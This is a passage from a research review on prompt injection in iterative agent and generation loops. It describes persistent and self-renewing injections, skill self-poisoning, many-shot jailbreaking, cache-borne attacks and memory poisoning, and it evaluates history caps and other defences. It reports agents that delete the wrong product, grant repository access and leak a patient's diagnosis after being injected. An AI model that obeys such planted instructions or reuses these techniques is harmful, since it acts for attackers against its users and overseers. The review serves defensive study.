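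A third experiment varied when the material arrived, with the same number of feedback rounds after it each time. Attacks succeeded in 43.5 per cent of cases when the material came before planning, and in 38.7, 34.4 and 29.9 per cent when it came after rounds one, two and three. This decline is evidence against the idea that the first round has a special power to correct, because material that arrived after that round should then have done better. An early plan is probably hard to change whether or not it is corrupted, which would make late attacks less effective against an uncorrupted plan, just as late feedback is less effective against a corrupted one. Zang and colleagues call this weakness initialization anchoring.

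They also varied the first plan directly, while keeping the attacker's material and the first tool result the same. The attack succeeded in 6.0 per cent of cases when the plan went against the attacker's direction, 17.3 per cent when it was neutral and 45.1 per cent when it mildly favoured that direction. With a strongly biased plan, the attack succeeded less often, in 37.4 per cent of cases, probably because the plan ignored the task's criteria so openly that the feedback exposed it. One discreet link on the library's page is closer to the mild case than a page full of advertisements would be.

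The agent's record of its earlier rounds reinforced the effect. When each round received only the task and the previous round, the attack's success rate fell from 43.5 to 30.7 per cent. When the researchers kept the full record but substituted neutral text for everything that supported the attacker, the rate fell to 27.2 per cent. Since the task included the attacker's material, shortening the history may have left the injection in place and removed only the agent's own earlier plans and feedback. A good part of the persistence therefore came from text the agent wrote itself.

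Correction also depended on evidence against the attacker's direction. Attacks succeeded in 58.8 per cent of cases when the tool results contained none of this evidence and in 18.3 per cent when they contained all of it. A link on the library's page that nobody questions is like the case with no evidence. Zang and colleagues then built an attack designed to survive the first round, which cut that round's mitigation rate to 21 per cent and succeeded in 76.1 per cent of cases on average. In a preliminary test of a defence, the program reduced the record after every round to steps, tool calls and evidence, dropping the agent's reasoning and interim conclusions. In one loop design, this lowered the new attack's success rate from 82 to 35 per cent.

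All of these experiments end in a single judgement after a few rounds, and the researchers made sure the tools held counterevidence. A web page goes through more revisions, and counterevidence may never come up, but the basic problem is the same. Chen and colleagues warn that blocking a harmful event does not repair the state that caused it, or anything the agent has since derived from that state. If the library deletes the planted comment in round 7, it still has to check every line added in versions 3 to 6.

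The effect of an injected input can also persist in a model's cache, where nobody can read it. The cache stores intermediate results for each token to save computation, and some systems delete an input but keep the results computed for later tokens while it was visible. Dobre and colleagues tested this with doctored images. The success rate of an ordinary attack fell to 0 per cent once the model could no longer attend to the image. The cache still held results computed while the image was visible, so this kind of persistence does not happen by default. Attacks optimised to survive the removal still succeeded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for two targets and 40 to 60 per cent for two others. With the text of the conversation held fixed, the attack worked only if the cache came from the hostile image, which shows that the cache carried the effect. The attacker needed full access to the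 model's internals, and a loop that recomputes everything from text each round would not retain such a cache.

### A source read again

An instruction can also seem to persist because the system keeps receiving it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to malware that works in seven stages. In the persistence stage, it separates persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. When persistence depends on retrieval, the attacker's text can stay outside the system, in a document that the program fetches again.

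The library would have this problem if its program downloaded the whole comment page every round instead of only the new comments. The comment from round 2 would then arrive again in round 6 as part of the latest feedback, so a three-round cap would not remove it. The hostile backend in Fu and colleagues' experiments had the same advantage. Clearing the history doesn't help in such cases, so the library has to remove the comment at its source or stop the program from fetching it.

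Instructions can also return from inside the system through re-entry, in which an instruction comes back into the carried history after its original text has dropped out. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary injected text disappeared from a sliding window when the window reached its limit, while text that caused the agent to renew it stayed in every run. Long-term memory can also bring instructions back across sessions, and *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found no general, steady decay in stored instructions as harmless interactions accumulated.

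### One action is enough

A short-lived instruction is not necessarily a minor one. Let p be the chance that the model carries out the attacker's action in a round when the comment is in its input. Over m such rounds, if they are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The comment from round 2 stays in the input for eight rounds under full history and for three under a three-round cap. With p at 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 94 per cent under full history and 66 per cent under the cap. Even if the comment were in the input for only one round, the chance would be 30 per cent. Shorter exposure reduces the number of attempts but does not limit the damage from one that succeeds.

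Li and colleagues describe two simulated cases. In the first, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent had earlier picked up a false product number, so it deleted the wrong item. When the attack came within a single interaction, the same model had asked for confirmation before deleting anything. In the second case, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent first asked the user for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name. It then gave that person access to the repository and returned the list of coffee shops. The owner could withdraw the access later, but could not recover any code the collaborator had already copied.

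Checking only the final output misses this kind of harm. If the library's program emailed each new version of the page to subscribers, a link that appeared only in version 3 would still reach their inboxes, but a check of version 10 would not find it.

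## When effects compound over rounds

A rising D is the first sign that an attack is compounding and not just persisting. But D can also rise when no round is more dangerous than the one before, because a comment that stays in view gives the attacker another chance each round. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of adding the shop link in each round, never removes it, and never adds it in clean runs. D would be 10 percentage points at version 3, 34 at version 6 and 57 at version 10, only because the attacker would have had eight tries by then.

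To separate growth from repetition, the library has to look at the runs that are still clean and ask how many of them gain the link next:

h(t) = (runs in which the link first appears in version t) / (runs with no link before version t)

The table applies this to three invented cases that look identical at version 3.

| Case | Runs with the link at version 3 | At version 6 | At version 10 | h(t) |
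|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10%, then zero |
| Repeated independent attempts | 10% | 34% | 57% | 10% every time |
| Compounding | 10% | 54% | 93% | Rises from 10% to 45% |

Real runs differ in how vulnerable they are, which lowers h(t) over the rounds because the most vulnerable runs gain the link early and leave the clean group. This is the survivor bias that complicated Zang and colleagues' mitigation rates. A flat h(t) could therefore hide some compounding, but repeated attempts at a fixed chance can never make it rise. The shape of a cumulative success curve is much weaker evidence of compounding. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied repeated attempts alone, with up to about 10,000 tries at getting open models of intermediate size past their safety training. Success did not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had reported, and the end of the curve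 depended on the hardest prompts in the test set.

A rising h(t) does not show what caused the rise. To test whether the earlier rounds did, the library could rerun a late round with the same page and comment but without those rounds. If the chance drops back to its original level, the carried history was responsible. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) gives some reason to expect such an effect, since it found that with a large computing budget, a longer input helped an attacker more than extra attempts did.

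### More examples in the input

Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking turns this ability against safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its training taught it to refuse. In the many-shot version, the attacker fills one long request with examples, or shots, of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anil and colleagues described the attack in 2024. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports their central finding, a power law, and replicates it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In its simplest form the law is

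NLL(n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples and C and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, so a lower value means a likelier response.

With C = 8 and α = 0.5, chosen only for easy arithmetic, the NLL is 8 after one example, 4 after four, 2 after 16 and 1 after 64. The probability of the response rises from 0.03 per cent to 2, 14 and 37 per cent. Without this compounding, 64 independent attempts at 0.03 per cent each would have only about a 2 per cent chance of at least one success. The law has no threshold below which examples are harmless, although each new example lowers the NLL by less than the one before.

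The success rates from that period are now out of date. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports a rate of nearly 80 per cent against Claude 2.0 with up to 128 examples. Later results are less regular. *PANDAS* (2025) tested open models of about eight billion parameters, released after Anil and colleagues' paper, and found that extra examples did not bring the gains seen in larger models. It suggests that small models retain long inputs less well, and that safety training against attacks of one particular length could make success rise and fall as examples accumulate. An improved version of the attack still succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples.

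The underlying effect was still present in 2026. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that harmful examples shift a model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal, and that the shift depends on the number of examples. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the input greatly reduced the attack's success, both on open models and on models available only through a commercial interface. The accumulated effect can therefore be at least partly reversed without deleting the examples that caused it.

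A generation loop with full history could build up such examples, because each hostile comment followed by a version that obeys it is one more demonstration of obedience. If an attacker commented in every round and the model always complied, the input for version 10 would contain eight complete demonstrations under full history and two under a three-round cap. Many-shot attacks typically use dozens or hundreds, so a ten-round loop is at the very bottom of the curve. The curve also may not apply here, because it describes how examples weaken a trained refusal, and models aren't trained to refuse to add a link to a shop. Jailbreaks that escalate gradually over a conversation work differently, because each request makes the model more likely to accept the next.

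### Imitation of the model's own output

The attacker writes the examples in a many-shot attack, but a loop can also generate them itself, because the model keeps reading its own earlier output. In Zang and colleagues' planning experiments, this earlier output made an attack slower to correct but did not make it grow. Wang's 20-turn tests come closer to showing growth, since some injected behaviours appeared only in later turns, but the samples were very small.

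Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, measured imitation directly in coding agents that write their own tools. Each agent keeps a library of small reusable programs, called skills. For each task, it retrieves the five skills whose descriptions fit best, uses them as patterns for a new skill, and stores the result for future tasks. The attacker publishes skills with malicious code hidden in what looks like routine supporting code. An agent that copies the pattern writes the malicious code into its own new skill, then stores and runs it. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning, and it can happen when the agent reads a planted skill without running it.

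The researchers put eight planted skills among 232 harmless ones and ran six models on 153 software tasks. The agent stored a new malicious skill in 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. In control runs, which used the same skills without the malicious code or its wrapping, the measured rate was 0.7 to 13.7 per cent. The attack raised the rate by at least 18 percentage points for every model, so the main result holds despite the nonzero control rates.

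The controls do weaken Wu and colleagues' secondary claim that ordinary imitation is enough. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 11.1 per cent when the planted skills had the malicious code but no special wrapping. But the same model scored 13.7 per cent with no malicious code to copy, so the 11.1 per cent may be only background matches in the detection method.

The researchers ran the agents for several rounds, which let them compare how often a model copied a planted skill with how often it copied an infected skill it had written itself. Four models retrieved enough of their own infected skills for this comparison. Devstral copied both kinds equally often. Qwen3, Gemma4 and GPT-OSS copied their own infected skills 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as planted ones. For Qwen3, the rate was 63 per cent for its own and 44 per cent for planted ones. Wu and colleagues leave the cause open.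 A model may find code in its own style easier to imitate. Selection could also explain the difference, because the infected skills that a model retrieves again may be the ones that suit its tasks best.

### Copies that produce further copies

Self-imitation makes an attack multiply only if each copy leads, on average, to more than one new copy. Wu and colleagues tested this over five further rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all the tasks, and the researchers then replaced half of the library's non-planted skills with ones the agent had just written. They put the planted skills back every round in one condition and withdrew them after the first round in the other, so any later infection there had to come from the agent's own copies.

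With the planted skills present throughout, Qwen3's self-poisoning rate rose from 34.6 to 66.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro levelled off at about 53 per cent, and the other four models stayed close to their initial rates. This condition mixes compounding with repetition, because the attacker can act again every round. Withdrawing the planted skills tests compounding more cleanly. Qwen3 still climbed to 68 per cent in that condition, so its growth did not depend on the planted skills remaining present. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax dropped almost to zero.

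To explain the difference, Wu and colleagues use a branching process, the kind of model that epidemiologists use to predict whether an infection will spread. Each infected skill produces an average of ρ infected skills in the next round, where

ρ = c · q · φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill once it has retrieved it, q is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that make it into the next library. Starting from Z₀ infected skills, the expected number after t rounds is

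E[Zₜ] = Z₀ρᵗ

The infection dies out if ρ is below 1 and can grow without limit in the model if ρ is above 1, though any single line of copies may still die out by chance. If each line dies out with probability η, at least one of Z₀ independent lines survives with probability 1 − η^Z₀. With η at 0.5, one infected skill has a 50 per cent chance of starting a lasting infection, and eight have a 99.6 per cent chance.

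For Qwen3, the measured values c = 0.442, q = 18.25 and φ = 0.910 give a ρ of about 7.3. The table compares the predictions with the results after the researchers withdrew the planted skills.

| Model | Predicted ρ | Observed growth per round | Final rate as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.33 | 1.145 | 1.97 |
| Gemma4 | 4.44 | 1.035 | 1.19 |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.983 | 0.92 |
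| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.871 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.496 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.457 | 0.02 |

The model forecast poorly. It predicted a ρ above 1 for all six agents, but the infection grew in only two of them, and Gemma4's rise of about five percentage points is within the range of chance for 153 tasks. A rate that starts at 34.6 per cent and cannot exceed 100 per cent can grow by a factor of at most about 1.24 per round over five rounds, whatever the true ρ. This limit explains part of the mismatch, but not the collapses.

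Wu and colleagues traced those to retrieval. They had calculated q by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library. In the real library, infected skills competed with the agent's other skills for the same five places, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax retrieved none of their own infected skills in 765 opportunities each. Their skills were tailored to particular tasks, while Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general-purpose helpers that kept matching new tasks. The researchers did not test which skills displaced the infected ones. The form of the branching equation still holds, in that a copy has to be both attractive to imitate and easy to find again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest self-poisoning rate in the single-round test and the steepest collapse afterwards.

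The equation also suggests two defences. The first is a short standing instruction to treat demands for copying inside retrieved skills as untrusted, which lowers c. In the main attack, it cut the self-poisoning rate to 1.8 per cent or less, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. The second is to keep every skill the agent writes out of retrieval until a trusted curator signs it, which lowers q to almost zero. Wu and colleagues prove that this stops the spread if nobody can forge the signature and no unsigned skill reaches the model by another route, but it does not stop the first infection.

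The library's page has much less room for this kind of growth. Each version has one successor, so one link normally leads to at most one link in the next version. An instruction can also get the model to write it out again every round, which matters most under a history cap, but each copy still produces only one in the next round. The link or the instruction could multiply if the model repeated the link elsewhere on the page, or if the library used the page as a template for its branches.

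### Drift without an attacker

Loops also make their output worse when nobody attacks them. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten short C and Java programs that had passed security reviews and asked GPT-4o to improve them repeatedly. They used four styles of request: make the code more efficient, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better. Each program went through ten rounds in each style, with every output becoming the next input and no human edits between rounds. They checked the resulting 400 code samples with several analysis tools and by hand.

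The paper's headline result is a 37.6 per cent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the body of the paper does not show how this figure was calculated. It cannot be an increase over the original programs, in which the reviews had found no vulnerabilities, and the paper gives no other baseline. The average numbers of vulnerabilities per sample are more informative. They were 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

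The averages suggest that later rounds added vulnerabilities more slowly than early ones, although Shukla and colleagues describe the increase as accelerating. Taking the midpoint of each group of rounds, the net gain was about 0.7 vulnerabilities per round in the first half and about 0.4 in the second. The total kept rising because old mistakes stayed in the code and later rounds added new ones. It would also rise in a loop where the chance of a new mistake stayed constant or even fell, so the data show that vulnerabilities accumulated but don't prove that they compounded.

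In one sequence, the model was asked to make a safe memory function more efficient and removed its bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had built its own memory pool, with several places where the program used memory it had already released. The results varied by type of request, with 158 distinct vulnerabilities from requests for features and 38 from requests for security. Even among the security requests, only 27 per cent of rounds made the code safer on balance, and most of those rounds came early.

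Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a larger test of 288 ten-round chains (2,880 refinement steps), using 24 programs in Python and Java, four styles of request and three models. In a preliminary study with GPT-4o, 43.7 per cent of 96 chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. They counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a static analyser, which looks for known faults in code without running it. As in Shukla and colleagues' results, requests for features did the most damage (52.8 per cent of chains) and requests for security the least (28.6 per cent).

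The three models in the main test appeared to do much better. The number of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose in 10.5 per cent of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. The average change per chain was +0.13, −0.01 and −0.13 vulnerabilities respectively, so improvements in some chains roughly balanced losses in others. But the GPT-4o figure covers vulnerabilities of every severity, so the comparison cannot establish that newer models drift less. A separate review by another language model found that reliability had worsened in about half of the chains, but those numbers are hard to use because the overall rate for DeepSeek-V3, 46.9 per cent, is lower than the rate in every one of the six task categories that make it up.

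### When static analysis helps and when it hurts

None of those main tests returned a security scanner's findings to the model. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied a loop that did. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote code in Terraform, a language for setting up cloud servers and storage. A scanner called Checkov tested each version against security rules, a program sent any failures back to the model, and the model tried again up to five times. The researchers analysed 5,968 timelines, each covering one task under one configuration.

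The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2 per cent in the first version to 83.4 per cent after four repairs, then fell to 82.6 per cent after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos attribute the drop to repairs that broke code that had worked. Selection may be as important, because a timeline ended as soon as its code passed every check. The averages therefore cover 2,649 timelines at the start but only 1,029 at the end, when the cases hardest to repair were overrepresented. The experiment also had no arm without scanner feedback, and the loop returned syntax errors as well as security failures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scanner.

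Repairs broke security in some timelines, probably between 3.3 and 13.8 per cent of them. The higher figure counts every timeline in which a previously passed check failed after a repair. This can overcount, because one check can apply to several parts of the code. If one storage area passes and another fails, both before and after the repair, the check is counted as a new failure even though nothing has changed. The lower figure counts only timelines in which a check passed everywhere before the repair and failed everywhere after it, so it misses repairs that damaged just one of two storage areas.

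By the broader count, 22.8 per cent of first repairs broke something, rising to 29.5 per cent of third repairs and falling to 20.8 per cent of fifth repairs. More than a third of the broken checks later passed again, usually after the next repair. This is poor evidence of compounding, because the damage peaked halfway through and was often reversed. The damage was more closely related to the size of the rewrite than to the repair round. Repairs that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for those that did not.

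Chen, Bian and colleagues used static analysis to reject any revision that introduced new vulnerabilities. They tested this on GPT-5-Nano and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for damage that Semgrep's rules do not cover, such as missing safeguards.

| Protection | Chains worse according to Semgrep | Chains with more hidden security faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Reject on new Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
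| Reject on failed tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject on either | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

The gate eliminated the faults that Semgrep could detect, but hidden faults became more common. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked user input. The remaining code matched no known fault, so it passed. The researchers suggest that a clean scan leads models to make larger rewrites. But if each method ran on 96 chains, as the percentages suggest, the number with hidden faults rose from 12 to 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding a test requirement to the same gate brought the rate back to 12.5 per cent, which is further evidence against a strong harmful effect. It is safer to conclude that the gate did not reduce hidden faults. The full system, which also protects security-critical code from deletion,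 reduced the number of affected chains to about two, though it completed only 77 per cent of the requested refinements.

The two studies are compatible. In both, static analysis improved the results that the analyser could measure. Agyekum and Santos had no second reviewer, so their higher pass rate does not rule out the kind of hidden loss found in the other study.

### How much of the growth belongs to the attack

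Only one of these experiments shows clear compounding under attack in a working loop, and only for one of its six models, Qwen3. That model's self-poisoning rate nearly doubled after the planted skills had gone. Background matches cannot explain its final rate of 68 per cent, because its control rate was only 4.6 per cent. Many-shot jailbreaking shows that accumulated examples can make a model more compliant, but only within a single request that the attacker wrote in full. The effect shrank from round to round in the loops that Zang and colleagues attacked, and it did not increase steadily in Zhao and colleagues' prompt optimizers.

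Ordinary drift has broader support, from three studies and several models, though the models are old and the size of the effect varies widely. GPT-4o's code went from about two vulnerabilities to six with no attacker involved. If a comment planted in the first round had asked for looser security, a researcher who looked only at the attacked runs could have blamed the comment for the whole increase.

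How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Ordinary revision will almost never add a link to one particular shop, so b(d) stays near zero and nearly all such links in attacked runs come from the attack. But a loop can produce weaker code or a less accurate page without any attack. To find out whether hostile comments had made its page less reliable by version 10, the library would also have to count the errors in version 10 of the clean runs.

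## The argument for capping history, premise by premise

Capping history should stop both persistence and compounding, because a model cannot obey or imitate text it no longer receives. Designers can impose a cap in at least four ways, which differ in how long a planted comment stays in the model's context.

| Cap | What the model receives from earlier rounds | Rounds in which one planted comment is in view |
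|---|---|---|
| Last k rounds | The latest k versions and the comments on them | k |
| Token limit | The most recent text, up to a fixed length | Depends on the length of later rounds |
| Limit on turns | Everything until the session ends after n rounds, then nothing | From 0 to n − 1, depending on when it arrives |
| Restart from the artifact alone | The latest version and the newest comments on it | 1 |

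Restarting from the artifact alone is the same as capping history at one round (k = 1). A revision loop cannot use a lower cap, because the model needs both the page and the comments to make the revision.

Under a token limit, the length of other people's comments determines how long the planted one stays in the window. If the limit is 6,000 tokens and each round takes up 2,000, the window holds three rounds. If later rounds shrink to 500 tokens, it holds twelve. A very long comment pushes the library's own corrections out early. A cap on rounds avoids both problems, but it does not limit the total number of tokens, since a single round can be any length.

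Microsoft limited chat turns in 2023, soon after it opened its Bing chatbot to early users. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* then announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's stated reason was that very long sessions can "confuse the underlying chat model", and it did not cite injected instructions as a reason.

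The limit made little difference to most users. According to Microsoft, the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that the company began to loosen the limit within days, raising it to six turns per session. Such a limit is more disruptive for a generation loop, because the work continues from one session to the next. Someone has to copy the latest version of the artifact into each new session, so the limit amounts to an occasional restart from that artifact.

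### The five premises

As a defence against injection, the argument for a cap runs as follows:

1. An injected instruction affects the output only while its text is in the model's input.
2. The cap removes that text after a known number of rounds.
3. Nothing writes the text back into the input.
4. The harm done before the text drops out is tolerable.
5. The loop did not need the other material that dropped out with it.

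If an instruction has an effect only while it is in the context, is removed on schedule and never returns, its influence ends within k rounds. If the harm up to that point is tolerable and the removed material was not needed, the designer gets this protection without any real loss. The conclusion follows from these premises, so the case for capping history depends on whether they are true.

### Acting only while in view

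The claim that an instruction acts only while in view is nearly true if taken literally. A model cannot follow a sentence that is missing from its input, apart from unusual cases such as the retained cache that Dobre and colleagues studied. Removing the instruction therefore stops an attack that needs the agent to follow it repeatedly, such as one that sends out data in every round. But an attack that places a link on a page needs the model to follow the instruction only once, because ordinary revision then keeps the link in later versions.

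Removing the history does not reliably stop the model from repeating its own draft. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise short texts until they met checkable rules, such as an exact word count. The models had up to eight revisions, and a program reported every remaining violation after each round. Depending on the type of rule, 79 to 90 per cent of failed runs included a draft identical to an earlier one.

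In 60 cases where GLM-4 9B, a small open model, had begun to repeat itself, the researchers removed all earlier rounds and kept only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The next draft still repeated the current one exactly a third of the time, although the report listed everything wrong with the current draft. The model has even less reason to remove a shop link that no comment mentions.

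An injected instruction can also outlast the cap through long-term memory. *MemHarmBench* describes agents that save an outsider's instruction as a standing preference and follow it in later sessions. Capping the transcript does not remove these saved entries.

### Removing it on schedule

A cap on rounds removes each comment on time, but another hostile comment may already have arrived. As an illustration, assume that each round's feedback contains a fresh injection with probability q, independently of the other rounds. The input is clean only if none of the last k rounds brought one, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The share of rounds with an injection in view is therefore

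1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 2 per cent, the share is 5.9 per cent for k = 3 and 63.6 per cent for k = 50. In the library's tenth round, the chance would be 16.6 per cent with the full history of nine rounds of comments, compared with 5.9 per cent under the three-round cap. When injections are rare, the share is close to kq, so halving the window roughly halves the exposure. A short window also limits how many hostile examples can accumulate and contribute to the many-shot effect.

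The assumption of independent rounds fits stray injections better than a determined attacker. Someone who comments in every round makes q equal to 1, so the input is never clean, whatever the cap. Downloading the whole comment page each round has the same effect.

### Writing it back

The model can also renew the instruction through re-entry, by copying it into its own output. As a second illustration, suppose it does this with probability r in each round where the instruction is in view, again independently of other rounds. Each copy restarts the countdown, so the instruction disappears only after k consecutive rounds without a copy.

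Let Eₖ be the expected number of rounds for which the instruction stays in view. The loop first needs k − 1 copy-free rounds in a row, which takes Eₖ₋₁ rounds on average, and then one more. With probability r, that extra round produces a copy and the count starts again, so

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + rEₖ

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

Eₖ = ((1 − r)⁻ᵏ − 1) / r

| Chance of a copy per round | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
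|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
| r = 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 41.6 |
| r = 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 2,046 |
| r = 1 | Endless | Endless | Endless |

A tight cap works well against an instruction that the model seldom copies. At r = 0.2, cutting the window from ten rounds to three shortens the instruction's expected life by almost nine-tenths. The cap works less well as copying becomes more reliable. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with coding agents, Qwen3 copied a planted skill 44 per cent of the time. A loop with that rate and a three-round cap would keep an instruction in the window for about 11 rounds, which is longer than the library's process.

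An average r can hide the worst attacks. Suppose the model never copies half of all injections and copies the other half with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the expected life under a ten-round cap is about 210 rounds rather than 41.6, because the injections with the higher r last much longer.

The formula also applies to the link. The latest version of the page is always in the input, so a planted line has at least one chance to survive each round. If the model keeps an unchallenged line 95 per cent of the time, the line lasts 20 rounds on average, even when the program restarts from the page alone.

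### An attack built to renew itself

*Zombie Agents* tested renewal directly, using web agents built on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, with tools to search, read pages and run commands. In an exposure phase, harmless-looking tasks led the agent to a hostile page. The agent then worked on unrelated web queries in a trigger phase of 20 rounds, while the researchers recorded how often it carried out the attacker's commands. They compared their attack with four ordinary injections without a means of renewal and averaged the results over three runs.

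One type of agent had a sliding window, which truncates history at a token limit. It encountered the hostile page in three exposure rounds. The ordinary injections dropped out of the input once the window filled, as the argument for capping predicts. The self-renewing injection stayed in the input in all 20 trigger rounds because it led the agent to open the hostile page again. Each visit added a new copy to the most recent text, which replaced the old copies the window discarded.

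Retention can be this complete even if the agent obeys only some of the time. If a window held ten rounds and the agent reopened the page in a random half of them, the chance of a ten-round gap anywhere in 20 rounds would be only about 0.6 per cent. A long window therefore makes renewal easy. But the attack depends on the page. It stops if the page goes offline or the program refuses to fetch it, and it could not work in this form if the library's model could not open web pages.

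The other type of agent retrieved entries from a long-term memory that held 3,000 of them. The researchers exposed it to the hostile content 300 times. Their attack left about 240 copies of the instruction in the memory, compared with about 100 for the ordinary injections. The 240 copies made up only 7 or 8 per cent of the memory, but when the agent retrieved 50 entries for a task, about 23 of them were malicious.

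Attack success depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. Attacks succeeded in about 77 per cent of trigger rounds when the agent stored raw history, about 12 per cent when it stored written reflections, and between 3 and 15 per cent when it stored condensed lessons. Three common defences that reword the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text, still left the success rate above 60 per cent.

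Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that the retrieval attack needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so it would fail on a memory that removes duplicates. They add that the researchers tested the attack only on agents they had built themselves. The first objection is a good reason to doubt the retrieval figures, although an experiment with 300 exposures does not show that 300 are necessary. That objection does not affect the sliding-window result, which took three exposures and relied on repeated visits instead of stored duplicates. The second objection identifies a limitation of both results.

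The sliding-window result refutes the general claim that nothing writes an instruction back, but it does not show that renewal is common. The ordinary injections in the same experiment all dropped out, so a cap still protects against attackers who have not planned for it.

### Harm before the text drops out

As the earlier formula for repeated attempts implies, a cap helps most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Let p again be the attacker's chance of success in one round, and let τ be the highest overall chance of harm that the designer will accept. If rounds are independent, the cap has to satisfy

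k ≤ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

With τ at 10 per cent and p at 2 per cent, the longest acceptable window is five rounds. If p is greater than τ, for example at 30 per cent, no cap can meet the target, because even a restart from the artifact alone allows one attempt. The hostile test output in Fu and colleagues' experiments nearly always succeeded, without having to survive any limit on history.

How much early harm is tolerable depends on what the system can do between rounds, and sometimes even one harmful round is too many. In a case study in *Zombie Agents*, a clinic's agent picks up an instruction from a medical forum. When a doctor later asks for a summary of a patient's history, the agent also sends the diagnosis to the attacker.

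The library has more room for error. If it publishes only version 10, a link that appears in version 3 and disappears by version 6 harms nobody. But delaying publication protects visitors only if the link is gone by version 10, and the cap cannot guarantee that. Checking version 10 before publication would help the library more than shortening the window.

### What else drops out

A cap discards text by age, so it removes the library's own comments as well as the attacker's. Suppose a librarian writes in round 1 that the page must not link to shops. Under a three-round cap, her comment is in view in rounds 2 to 4 and the planted comment from round 2 in rounds 3 to 5. In round 5, the model reads the attacker's request without the rule against it, which could not happen under full history. The library can prevent this by putting standing rules in the system instruction, outside the capped history.

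Most of the material a cap removes is not a rule of this kind, and the harm from losing it varies. An important factor is whether the newest input repeats it. Jiang and colleagues' loops are close to ideal for a cap in this respect, because each report lists every remaining fault. For the 60 cases in which GLM-4 9B had begun repeating itself, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds stayed in the input.

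| Earlier rounds kept, besides the current draft and report | Equivalent cap | Next draft was new | Run eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Two | k = 3 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| One | k = 2 | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| None | k = 1 | 66.7% | 5.0% |

Less history made the model try something new much more often, but this rarely led to success. The 5.0 per cent in the last row represents three runs. In a larger comparison of the same kind, removing all earlier rounds also raised final success, from 10.8 to 21.7 per cent in 83 cases with Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 8.3 per cent in 120 cases with GLM-4 9B.

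The effect varied across models. Jiang and colleagues also tested 868 cases with three other models on three kinds of task. In four of the nine combinations of model and task, a restart made the model more likely to repeat an old draft. One reason is that some drafts had already repeated at the first revision, so a restart recreated the input that had produced the repeat. The final success rate changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 percentage points in eight combinations, and the ninth had only 11 cases.

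These results give no sign that the models needed their old rounds, but the researchers selected cases in which the loop was already stuck, so the history was mostly failed drafts. A run that was going well might lose more from a cap. These tests also used small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged at least 99 per cent success with full history, which left little for a cap to improve or damage.

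### When feedback does not repeat itself

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared full history with a policy that kept only the latest answer and the three most recent pieces of feedback. A simulated expert pointed out the earliest serious error in each answer without revealing the solution. The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the larger models had solved after four rounds of feedback.

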